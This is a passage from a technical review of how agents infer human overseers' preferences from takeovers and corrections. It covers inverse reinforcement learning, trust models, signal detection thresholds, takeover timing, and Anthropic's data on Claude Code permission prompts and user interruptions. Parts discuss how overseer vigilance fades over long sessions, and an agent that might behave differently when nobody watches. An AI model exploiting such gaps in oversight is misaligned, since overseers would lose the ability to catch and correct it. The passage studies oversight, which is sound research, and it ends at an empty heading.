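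Rawat and Rust survey this field together with its counterpart in econometrics. MILE relies on the fact that Boltzmann choices reveal only differences in value, which also means that many reward functions can explain the same choices. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), two reward functions lead to the same Boltzmann behaviour exactly when one can be turned into the other by two kinds of change. One shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The other is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number h(s) to each state and adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

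In the corridor, let *h* be 10 in the narrow stretch and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The robot then gains 9 for entering the narrow stretch, loses 1 for each further step in it and loses 10 for leaving. Every action in the narrow stretch is now worth 10 less, while actions elsewhere keep their values. An overseer who follows the value-gap rule would take over exactly as before, but one who follows the absolute rule would take over much more often in the narrow stretch.

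The absolute rule avoids this ambiguity because it compares actions in every state with the same B. Econometricians do something similar when they assume they know the reward for one action in each state, which they call the *anchor action*. In Rawat and Rust's example, people reading serialized fiction can always quit, and the analyst sets the reward for quitting to zero. An emergency stop looks like a natural anchor action for takeovers.

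But Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption sets the wrong anchor, a model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. If stopping is worth 5 in the corridor but only 2 in the doorway, a learner that uses 5 everywhere will overrate every action in the doorway by 3 points. The error will be consistent with every takeover in the original log, and will show only when the robot has to choose between going through the doorway and going around it.

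More varied data can help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that choices in two environments identify the rewards up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. For an overseer, that could mean supervising the same robot on a dry floor and a wet one.

However, such proofs assume that the analyst knows how a person's choices follow from their rewards and beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that without this knowledge, the analyst can't uniquely split behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it, even after observing it in many environments. A takeover log fits an overseer who stops actions they dislike just as well as one with the opposite values who stops actions they like. A preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem in general. The analyst has to add an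 assumption about people that can't be inferred from the observations. In the threshold rule, that assumption is that people take over to prevent what they consider bad.

### Learning only the difference: MEReQ

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEREQ*, reduce the problem by not trying to learn the whole reward. They start with a robot that already performs its task well, and assume that its policy is the best noisy policy for some unknown reward *r*. The overseer wants mostly the same things, so their reward is

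$$r_{\text{overseer}} = r + \theta^\top f$$

The second part is the *residual reward*, a weighted sum of features *f* whose weights θ are learned by the method, MEReQ. In a highway simulation, the original reward favoured speed and penalized collisions, and the overseer's reward added a bonus for staying in the right-hand lane, so MEReQ only had to learn the lane bonus.

MEReQ estimates the residual by running the robot's current policy in a simulator and comparing the average features of that driving with those of the stretches in which the overseer was in control. If the overseer kept to the right more than the robot does, MEReQ raises the weight on the right-hand lane. It then updates the policy without working out *r*. It uses the original policy's log-probabilities in place of its values, much as MILE does, and adds the residual to them to form the new policy.

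Chen and colleagues counted how many steps the overseer had to control before the overseer's share of the driving fell below 5%. In a second task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a target, and the overseer wanted it to push near the bottom so the bottle wouldn't tip over. The simulated results below are averages of eight runs, and the human results are averages of three.

| Task and overseer | MEReQ | MEReQ without uninterrupted steps | Whole reward, starting from the trained policy | Whole reward, starting from a random policy |
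|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human | 654 | – | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human | 423 | – | 564 | 879 |

MEReQ learns only the difference between the human overseer's reward and the trained policy's. Compared with learning the whole reward from the same policy, this reduced the overseer's work by about half on the highway task and a quarter on the bottle task. But the experimenters had told the person what to prefer, and the features already included that preference. The trials therefore show how quickly MEReQ learns a preference its designers anticipated, but don't test whether it would find one they had left out.

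MEReQ also uses uninterrupted steps. It adds the first part of each robot-controlled stretch to the data as though the overseer had been in control. The benefit is uncertain, because the added data reduced the overseer's work in the bottle task but not on the highway, and the margins of error overlap in both. Chen and colleagues call the technique a heuristic and say it steadies training once takeovers are rare. Under the threshold model, the technique gives the overseer's inaction too much weight, because it treats tolerated actions as preferred ones.

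The bottle simulation also shows that a policy can have a low takeover rate and still score poorly on the overseer's true reward. Chen and colleagues used that reward to score policies from six methods, each at a point where the overseer controlled no more than 10% of the steps. MEReQ's averaged −140, compared with −116 for the overseer's own policy, and the worst averaged −231. The simulated overseer took over when the arm was too high or the bottle had stalled, but the reward also penalized abrupt movements, so a robot could move abruptly and lose reward without triggering a takeover.

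MEReQ models what the overseer does while in control, but not why they took control at that moment. Wang also tested each of the method's two value functions on its own, and the results suggest that the moment is informative. The function learned from the robot's motion before each correction better predicted when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the function learned from the corrections. The function learned from the corrections was slightly better at inferring where the person wanted the object to go.

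Wang had no independent measure of what the participants valued and could judge the value functions only by these predictions. The result shows that the robot's motion before a takeover contains information about what the person wanted, even without the correction that followed. It doesn't show that a robot could discover a person's goal from takeovers alone, because the training used the true goals.

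## How human operators decide to take over from automation

In the models so far, the overseer's threshold B is simply given. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have tried to find out what sets it by watching people run simulated plants, supervise robot arms and sit in self-driving cars. Much of their work explains a takeover by what people believe about the machine and themselves, so two people who want the same outcome but hold different beliefs may take over at different points.

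### Trust against self-confidence

The classic study is John Lee and Neville Moray's *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994). Operators ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could leave its controllers on automatic or run them by hand. They generally used automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and switched to manual when the reverse was true. A time-series model based on trust and self-confidence, with an allowance for each operator's bias, accounted for most of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers.

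This is a threshold rule in which the operator's self-confidence serves as the threshold, B. Trust reflects what the operator expects if the machine carries on, and self-confidence reflects what they expect if they take over. Suppose a clean run through the narrow stretch of the corridor is worth 10 and a collision is worth 0. An overseer who expects the robot to get through eight times in ten, and themselves six times in ten, compares 8 with 6 and leaves the robot alone. After a week's practice with the joystick, they expect to get through nine times in ten, so B rises from 6 to 9 and they take over from the same robot in the same place. A learner that assumed a fixed B would wrongly infer that the overseer had come to think less of the robot's driving.

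### Trust that changes with performance

Either belief can be wrong. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes people who stopped a robot arm from moving a wine glass because they feared the glass would break, although the arm could handle it. The paper models trust as a hidden state, which the robot can't observe but can estimate from what the person does.

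In their task, the robot clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. The rewards are the same for everyone:

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

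If the person believes that the robot will succeed with probability *b*, letting it try is worth b·r_S + (1 − b)·r_F, where r_S and r_F are the rewards for success and failure. Stepping in is worth 0. Chen and colleagues use the logistic rule with B = 0 and no adjustable noise:

$$P(\text{takeover})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F}}$$

For the glass, letting the robot try is worth 12*b* − 9, where *b* is the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will succeed. The person should therefore step in unless *b* is above 0.75. For the can, the break-even point is two thirds, and for a bottle, stepping in is never the better choice. In the model, a person with *b* = 0.9 takes over 14% of the time when the robot reaches for the glass, and one with *b* = 0.6 does so 86% of the time. For a bottle, the rates are 29% and 35%. The bottle rates look too high. They result from the fixed noise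 level, under which even someone certain of success would step in 27% of the time.

The belief *b* rises with trust, which Chen and colleagues measured on a seven-point scale. Among 222 online participants, trust rose after the robot succeeded and fell after it failed, and it fell furthest when it had been high. When the person stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly. Early distrust can therefore persist, because someone who always picks up the glass never sees the robot succeed.

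In this model, trust changes Q, the value of letting the robot act, while B stays at 0.

The statistical evidence for the trust model is weak. Its log-likelihood was −153.4, versus −156.4 for a version in which beliefs never change, but it has at least three more free parameters, and a standard penalty for them would cancel nearly all of that gain. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues compared a robot that went straight for the glass with one that cleared the bottles first and left the glass until last. Neither robot ever failed. With the second robot, the takeover rate for the glass was 31% lower among 201 online participants and 71% lower among 20 people working with a real arm. The object and the robot's ability were the same, and only the history differed. However, the two groups' average trust ratings did not differ significantly, which Chen and colleagues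 suggest is partly because early successes count for more. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that history affects takeovers than that trust is the reason.

### Where the threshold should be

An overseer who can't judge perfectly will sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes fail to take over when needed, and reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. *Signal detection theory* describes this tradeoff for anyone separating signal from noise, and it gives the best threshold for a given situation.

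Suppose the robot either drives straight, which is worth 8, or drifts, which is worth 3. The overseer wants to stop only the drifts and judges values with an error of σ = 2. Their *sensitivity*, d′, is the difference between the two values divided by σ, here (8 − 3)/2 = 2.5, and it limits how well they can tell drifts from straight driving. Their *criterion*, the threshold B, sets the balance between missed drifts and needless takeovers.

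Let *p* be the share of actions that are drifts, C_M the cost of missing a drift and C_F the cost of a needless takeover. When an action looks as if it were worth *x*, the overseer should take over if the expected cost of letting it pass is higher:

$$p\,f_D(x)\,C_M>(1-p)\,f_S(x)\,C_F$$

Here f_D and f_S are the bell curves of judged values for drifting and holding straight, centred on μ_D = 3 and μ_S = 8. Taking logarithms and solving for *x* turns this condition into a threshold, x < B*, where

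$$B^*=\frac{\mu_S+\mu_D}{2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu_S-\mu_D}\,\ln\frac{p\,C_M}{(1-p)\,C_F}$$

The first term is the midpoint, 5.5. The second term raises the threshold when drifts are common or missing one has serious consequences, and lowers it when drifts are rare or needless takeovers have serious consequences. With these numbers, the factor in front of the logarithm is 4/5 = 0.8.

| Share of drifts | Cost of a miss relative to a needless takeover | Best B | Drifts caught | Straight driving interrupted |
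|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 5.5 | 89% | 11% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 3.7 | 64% | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 6.1 | 94% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 4.2 | 73% | 3% |

The last two rows could describe one overseer before and after the robot has been trained. Drifts become ten times rarer, so the best threshold falls from 6.1 to 4.2, and the overseer lets 27% of drifts pass instead of 6%, despite disliking drifting as much as before. A learner that kept the threshold B at 6.1 would infer from the new takeover rate that drifting was worth about 4.9, not 3. Any agent that learns from takeovers risks this error, because its own improvement changes *p*.

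### Stricter with the better robot

People don't necessarily move their thresholds in the recommended direction. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes in matching holes. The arm's planned motion would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and in 25% for the other half. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. They corrected the more competent robot earlier and missed fewer of its failures. Wang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot more.

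| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Planned failures that people did not correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Planned successes that people corrected | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Share of the path still to go at the correction (most direct motions) | 14% | 5% |

Signal detection theory separates two possible explanations, a difference in sensitivity and a difference in threshold. The error rates in the table imply a sensitivity of about 3.2 for the competent robot and 3.3 for the incompetent one, so people distinguished failures from successes about equally well in both groups. The threshold, however, was about 0.3 standard deviations above the midpoint for the competent robot and 0.4 below it for the incompetent one. If each kind of mistake was as bad in one group as in the other, the failure rates alone should have made the threshold about 0.7 standard deviations lower for the competent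 robot, but it was about 0.7 higher. These figures are rough because they come from group averages, and people varied a great deal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Arm fatigue is another possible explanation, since the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections. But people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, whereas fatigue would be expected to cause more misses later on.

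Wang and colleagues advise learners to put less weight on the absence of a correction when the robot is competent, because 7.1% of that robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with 4.1% for the incompetent robot. Those percentages are hard to reconcile with the error rates in the table. If a competent robot plans failures in 25% of its attempts and people miss 2.8% of them, only about 1% of its uncorrected attempts should be failures. The same calculation gives about 26% for the incompetent robot. On those figures, the absence of a correction is a much less reliable sign of success for the incompetent robot, even though its overseers rarely interrupted without cause.

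### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory predicts whether a person takes over but not when. *Accumulator models* predict both by assuming that the person adds up evidence over time and acts once the total reaches a bound.

Suppose one overseer takes over when the running total of the shortfall, B − Q, reaches 4, and a second takes over when the shortfall itself reaches 4. If the shortfall grows by 2 points per second, both act after two seconds, because the area under the line is then ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. If it grows by 8 points per second, the second overseer acts after half a second, while the first acts after a full second, when the shortfall has reached 8. If the shortfall stays at 1, the first overseer acts after four seconds and the second never acts. A learner that reads the value Q at the moment of takeover would always get B − 4 from the second overseer, but its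 reading from the first would vary with how fast the problem developed.

Goodridge, Mole and colleagues (2022), in *Steering is initiated based on error accumulation*, tested the two ideas on 20 drivers in a simulator. The car moved at a steady 8 metres per second, and drivers had to steer back onto a line that appeared on the ground for 2.5 seconds at a time. The car started out pointing 1 or 2 degrees away from the line, placed as though it had already travelled 0, 4 or 8 metres off course.

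At that speed, 4 metres is half a second of driving, but the first extra 4 metres brought the drivers' response forward by only 0.04 seconds, and the next 4 by 0.01. If the drivers had waited for the error to reach a fixed size, each extra 4 metres should have brought the response forward by the same amount. They also responded at larger errors when the error grew faster. Both patterns fit accumulation. Goodridge and colleagues add that an earlier lane-keeping study by Markkula and colleagues found longer gaps between small steering adjustments than between large ones.

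A fixed threshold could still be mostly right if the drivers' threshold was so low that the 4-metre and 8-metre starts had already crossed it. The drivers would then have responded to both almost immediately, and a fixed threshold would fail to explain only the last hundredth of a second. The drivers were also steering throughout and had instructions to respond as fast as possible, so their task differed from that of an overseer who watches a machine and may do nothing at all.

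### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. In most experiments, the car asked the driver to take over, and in a few the driver had to notice the problem unaided. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Comparisons within the same experiment show what lengthens or shortens it:

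| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the car reaches its limit | +1.35 s |
| Driver using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Driver doing a hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
| Car asks for a takeover, rather than giving no request | −0.58 s |
| Driver's second takeover, rather than the first | −1.00 s |

Tasks that tax the memory had no clear effect on average takeover time, while holding a phone or tablet had a large effect. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to notice and understand the request.

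Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the *ability* to take over quickly from the *motivation* to do so. A driver with 20 seconds to spare can check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. A slow takeover can therefore mean that the driver saw no need to hurry. If a model subtracts a fixed delay from every takeover time to estimate when the driver made the judgment, some of its estimates will be wrong. The average takeover times also exclude drivers who never responded, so they overstate how quickly people respond.

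In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) split takeover time into parts with an accumulator called a drift–diffusion model. Evidence *x* grows at an average rate *g*, called the drift rate, with random noise added, and the driver acts when it reaches a bound that falls with time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=g+\text{noise},\qquad a(t)=a_{\min}+(a_0-a_{\min})\,e^{-kt}$$

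A separate *non-decision time* covers noticing the request and moving the hands or feet. The falling bound represents growing urgency. With the fitted values (a₀ = 2.87, a_min = 0.37 and k = 0.29), the bound drops to about 1.8 after two seconds, so a decision requires less evidence as time passes.

The 64 drivers each approached a simulated construction site eight times, and a tone 150 metres before the site signalled them to take over. Some had read that their car's system needed two human interventions in 1,000 kilometres of testing and the others that it needed nine, but the cars behaved identically. In the fitted model, drivers who had read the better report had a non-decision time about a third of a second longer, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to less active monitoring. Experienced drivers had a slightly higher bound, so they waited for a little more evidence. Evidence accumulated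 faster at higher speeds.

But the model could not have attributed these effects differently, because Sheng and colleagues decided in advance that reported reliability would act on non-decision time, experience on the bound, and speed, lighting and visual motion on the drift rate. Drivers also had less time at higher speeds. They would reach the construction site in 5.4 seconds at 100 kilometres per hour, compared with 13.5 seconds at 40. A faster response at the higher speed may therefore reflect the motivation that Zhang and colleagues describe, with no change in how evidence accumulates. Every driver also had to take over to avoid a crash, so the model explains when people act on a request, but not whether, without a request, they would have objected to the car's driving.

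### Long sessions and software agents

Most of these experiments ask for a few takeovers within an hour or so. A person who approves a coding agent's commands may face hundreds of decisions in a day, nearly all of them routine. In a test of 1,053 paid professionals using its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic replaced one of the permission prompts with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The participants were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic published the result to explain why an automated check would replace most prompts.

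This looks like a failure of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events. If the testers also rejected about 3% of harmless commands, as Claude Code's ordinary users reject about 3% of all prompts, their sensitivity was about 0.8, far below the 3.2 of the people who watched the robot arm. Over a session, the decline may have occurred because testers stopped reading, which lowers sensitivity, or because they became more lenient after dozens of harmless prompts, which is optimal under signal detection theory when danger is rare. The rate of needless rejections would help to distinguish these explanations, because it should also have fallen, with sensitivity unchanged, if testers had only become more lenient.

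In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Growing trust would explain that increase, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupt 5% of the agent's turns (the stretches of work between one stop and the next), while more experienced users interrupt about 9%.

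Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it runs and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the rise may also occur because turns without approval prompts contain more unchecked actions to interrupt. People who stay for hundreds of sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A single log may therefore contain both trends, with interruptions falling as the agent improves and rising as users gain experience.

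Many interruptions aren't verdicts on an action at all. Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
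| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

In the last three rows, which make up 19% of interruptions, the user may not have disliked anything the agent did. A learner that treated every interruption as evidence of a value below B would penalize the agent even when the user stopped it because it had already helped enough.

### A threshold that moves

The human-factors evidence supports the central comparison in the threshold model. People weigh what they expect from the machine against what they expect from stepping in, and the stakes matter. In the data of Chen and colleagues, people took over most often for the glass, less often for the can and least often for the bottles. The evidence gives much less support to a constant B and to a decision based on a single instant. A rule that allows for both would have the overseer take over at the first time *t* at which

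$$\sum_{u\le t}\big(V_u-Q_u\big)\;\ge\;a_t$$

Here V_u is what the overseer expects at moment *u* from taking over, including the effort, which is a separate term in MILE. Q_u is what they expect from letting the agent continue, given their current trust in it, and a_t is the amount of evidence they require. If V never changes, the required amount is zero and the overseer considers only the current moment, the rule reduces to the familiar threshold rule, with V in the role of B. In this simple form, a long stretch of good performance by the agent lowers the total and delays the next takeover, so a working version would need the total to fade over time or stop at zero. The parts of the rule come from different tasks, and the evidence for each part doesn't establish the whole rule.

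To fit this rule, a designer would need data beyond a takeover log, such as the overseer's own success rate at the task and the agent's failure rate in each session. A formula for how B depends on the failure rate would help, but the evidence is mixed even on whether B rises or falls with it. An overseer who followed signal detection theory would become more lenient as the agent improved, whereas the participants studied by Wang and colleagues were stricter with the better robot. Designers who expect their agent to improve therefore have to remeasure the threshold as it does.

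## Judgments formed over a stretch of behaviour

The takeover rules of Spencer and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Korkmaz and Bıyık are *Markovian*, meaning that the overseer's decision depends only on the current state and the actions possible in it. An overseer who followed such a rule would treat a robot that has just reached a doorway exactly like one that has been stuck there for a minute. Recordings of real takeovers suggest that people don't do this, and there are good reasons not to.

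### Progress before a takeover

Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded eight people, who each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks. The arm was still learning, and the participants could take over at any time. All of them had experience controlling robots remotely. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 time steps.

The researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task and used its estimates to value each step. The value of the current action hardly distinguished takeovers from other moments, but the recent trend in the value of the robot's situation did, since it had usually been flat or falling before a takeover. This held for every participant and task.

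They turned the finding into a takeover rule. Let V(s_t) be the value of the state at step *t*. Progress, written D_t, is the change in this value over the last *k* steps, and the probability of a takeover depends on whether progress is below a threshold δ:

$$D_t=V(s_t)-V(s_{t-k}),\qquad P(\text{takeover at } t)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{when } D_t<\delta\\ \beta & \text{when } D_t\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

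Suppose the robot's situation is now worth 0.6. If its value *k* steps ago was 0.5, progress is 0.1, and if it was 0.8, progress is −0.2. With δ = −0.1, an overseer who follows this rule takes over with probability β in the first case and α in the second, although the state and the robot's next action are the same in both.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tried every *k* from 1 to 32 and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5. They chose a single pair for all participants and tasks, k = 9 and δ = −0.158, because it had the best F1 score. F1 combines *precision* (the share of predicted takeovers that were real) and *recall* (the share of real takeovers that the rule predicted). The table compares the tuned rule with one based on the value of the current action and with random guesses made at the real takeover rate.

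| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Judging by the random row, people took over on about 8.4% of steps. It follows that the progress rule flagged about 29% of all steps, and that people took over on 17.5% of the flagged steps and 4.6% of the others. For the action-value rule, the two rates were 11.4% and 6.9%. Recent progress is therefore clearly more informative, but more than four in five of its alarms were false. Its advantage may also be overstated, because Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning and test data only as held out, and any overlap would favour the rule they tuned.

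The tuned rule's negative threshold makes it better at detecting setbacks than stalls, which complicates the claim that people step in when progress stalls. A robot that stands still for nine steps makes progress of exactly 0, which is above the threshold of −0.158, so a stall alone doesn't trigger the rule. The value has to fall a lot. These tasks reward only reaching the goal, so with γ = 0.99 the value 50 steps from the goal is about 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.61. To trigger the rule, it would have to drop within nine steps to about 0.45, the value of a state 80 steps away. Dropping the object might do that. More than about 184 steps from the goal, the value is already below 0.158 and can't fall by that much.

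There are other reasons for caution. The values again come from a trained policy, so a participant with a different plan might have seen steady progress where these values showed none. Teegavarapu and colleagues also report that participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making "insufficient progress". If that wording came from the instructions, the participants were partly doing what they had been told. A slow reaction to a single bad action would also produce a similar pattern, because the value would already have fallen by the time the person took over.

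### Ranking algorithms with simulated overseers

The progress rule is meant for simulating human overseers. Researchers usually test the training methods they develop on simulated overseers. A poor simulation can favour the wrong method, so Teegavarapu and colleagues checked whether their simulated overseer would rank methods in the same order as real people would.

Four people supervised a simulated arm while it learned two tasks with each of six methods, for a total of 48 runs. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by their final success rates. They then repeated the exercise with three simulated overseers, which took over according to recent progress, the value of the current action, or chance. To compare each ranking with the human one, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

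$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d_i is the difference between a method's two ranks and *n* is the number of methods. The progress-based overseer reproduced the human ranking exactly, so ρ was 1. The other two overseers matched it less closely. The action-value overseer, for example, favoured HG-DAgger, which copies corrections.

Six methods can be ranked in 720 ways, so a random ranking would hardly ever match. But a perfect score is fragile with so few methods, since swapping two neighbours would lower ρ to 0.94. Two of the methods, RLIF and HIL, failed to learn within the time allowed when real people supervised them, so another set of runs could easily change their order. Three of the others are closely related: the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, which rewards the robot for the steps a person controls, and two versions of it with a part removed. The result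 supports using the progress rule to test these methods. The precision and recall are better evidence of how well the rule predicts when a particular person will step in.

### What prompts people to correct a moving arm

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used a much larger dataset to predict when people correct a robot. They used the shape-placing task from the earlier study of competent and incompetent robots. The data cover 120 people, 7,435 placements and 3,585 corrections, counting only the first correction in each placement.

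Their model describes the arm's planned motion with seven features at each moment. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, takes the whole series and outputs the probability that the person will have made a correction by each time step. The model predicts a correction at the point where this probability rises above 0.5 and stays there.

The baseline was the same network with one feature, based on the Boltzmann model of choice. This feature measures the efficiency of the path by adding the distance already travelled to the shortest distance still to go. If the gripper is 30 cm from the goal and moves 1 cm straight towards it, the total stays the same. If it moves 1 cm sideways, the total grows by about 1 cm, and the model treats the motion as worse.

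Across 200 random splits of the data, the seven-feature model had higher F1 scores than the baseline, especially when the data included corrections late in the motion. Its predicted number of corrections was also closer to the true number. Wang and colleagues then retrained the model, removing one feature at a time. They repeated this for corrections made within the first 70%, 80% and 90% of the motion, and within the whole motion.

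| Feature removed | Effect on the F1 score |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of the path | Fell at 80%, 90% and 100% |
| Whether the arm was heading straight for the goal | Fell at 80% and 90% |
| Whether its velocity matched a smooth path to the goal | Fell at 80% |
| Whether it kept the same direction as a moment before | Fell at 100% |
| Distance to the goal | Rose at 70%, 80% and 90% |

The other two features were the gripper's distance from where a smooth path would have taken it and how clearly the motion revealed its goal. Removing either one made little difference, and no single feature was essential.

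The last row of the table need not contradict the progress rule, even though distance to the goal is an obvious measure of progress. The rule uses the *change* in value, not its level, and the efficiency feature already records whether each movement brings the arm closer. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to distance than to cues such as direction and efficiency. The efficiency feature can't register a stall, though, because when the arm stops, neither the distance travelled nor the distance left changes, so standing still counts as perfectly efficient. The arm in this study followed planned paths and didn't get stuck, so the data can't be used to tell how people respond to stalls.

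Wang and colleagues conclude that decisions to correct are non-Markovian. Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because the baseline also received the history of its one feature. The comparison shows that several features predict better than one. To show that history matters, they needed to compare the full model with one given all seven features at the current moment only. The model also received the rest of the planned motion, including the part the person had prevented, so it could use information the person didn't have.

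### Inferring the goal from the moment of correction

If the timing of a correction depends on where the person wants the shape to go, a robot can infer the goal from the timing. Suppose the arm passes the blue hole on its way to the red one, and the person grabs it just after it passes blue. A correction at that moment is more likely if the shape belongs in the blue hole than if it belongs in the red one. If every goal was equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal is proportional to the probability that someone with that goal would have stepped in at that time.

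Wang and colleagues applied this to a grid of possible goals one centimetre apart. They compared an estimate based on the timing, one based on where and in which direction the person first pushed the arm, and one based on both. For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion, the combined estimate was closer to the true goal than the other two. The robot could therefore have guessed the goal more accurately before the person finished moving it.

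Timing stopped helping when the data included the latest corrections. By then the arm was often near the right hole, so the position of the person's grasp indicated the goal, and combining timing with the grasp gave a worse estimate than the grasp alone. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, since people usually released it very close to the goal.

This failure may come partly from how they combined the evidence. They raised the timing probability to the power 0.8 and the spatial probability to the power 0.2. They had chosen these weights for the start of a correction but used them everywhere. Suppose the release position favours the right hole by 100 to 1 and the timing favours a wrong one by 3 to 1. The weighted odds are 100^0.2 to 3^0.8, or about 2.5 to 2.4, so the robot would be almost undecided despite excellent spatial evidence. A weight that changed as the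 spatial evidence improved might have avoided this, although timing would still have added little.

### Why an overseer may wait

Most corrections in this study came late. An overseer who sees a problem and does nothing may be inattentive or slow, but may also be waiting on purpose, because the agent might recover and the overseer can still take over a moment later if it doesn't.

Suppose a robot has begun to drift towards the wall. Taking over now is worth 5. If the overseer waits one step, they believe there is a 40% chance that the robot will steer back by itself, which is worth 8. If it keeps drifting, they can take over closer to the wall, which is worth 4, or wait again. After seeing it fail to recover once, they believe its chance of recovering on the next step is one in three. If it fails again, it hits the wall, which is worth 0.

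| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Take over now | 5 |
| Never take over | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (⅓ × 8) = 4.8 |
| Wait one step, then take over if the robot is still drifting | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 4 = 5.6 |

Leaving the robot alone for good is worse than taking over, but waiting one step is better than both. A learner that used the rule Q(s,a) < B with B = 5 would infer from the uninterrupted step that drifting was worth at least 5 even with nobody to rescue the robot. The overseer values that at 4.8. They wait only because they can step in later, so an agent that took the waiting as approval and drifted when nobody was watching would be making a mistake.

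Waiting is better only if a late takeover still works. If the robot were moving so fast that a takeover at the second step was worth only 2, the overseer should then let it continue, since a one-in-three chance of 8 is worth 2.7. Waiting at the first step would be worth only 4.8, so the overseer should take over immediately.

Decisions about when to act, where waiting brings new information, are called *optimal stopping* problems. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, in *When Bayesians take over*, use one to model parents who watch a young child struggle with a task. The value of the situation at moment *t* is

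$$V_t=\max\{\,T,\;\; -c+p_t R+(1-p_t)V_{t+1}\,\}$$

Here T is the value of taking over, c is the cost of waiting a little longer, R is the reward if the child succeeds alone, and p_t is the parent's current estimate of the chance that the next attempt works. Each failure lowers p_t. The problem is solved by assuming that the parent takes over at some distant final moment and working backwards from there. The same method gives the result for the robot if T falls from 5 to 4 between the two steps.

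They compared the model with the behaviour of 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on unfamiliar hockey gear, a job with 11 parts. Parents took over more of the parts when they thought the child was less capable and when the part usually took children longer. They took over fewer when a note had described dressing as a chance to learn, which raises R in the model. For parents who thought their child was highly capable, the difficulty of the part made no detectable difference.

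The pattern fits the model, but the model's numbers are less convincing. If a part takes children 20 seconds on average, a parent in the model who rates the child 5 out of 5 estimates the child's chance of success at 1 in 20 per second. A parent who gives a rating of 3 estimates it at (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000, and so would expect the child to need more than two hours. Parents also gave their ratings afterwards, so some may have rated the child lower because they had just helped a lot. Finally, the test used the share of parts that parents took over, but a stopping model should be best at predicting how long they waited before taking over.

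### Waiting in practice

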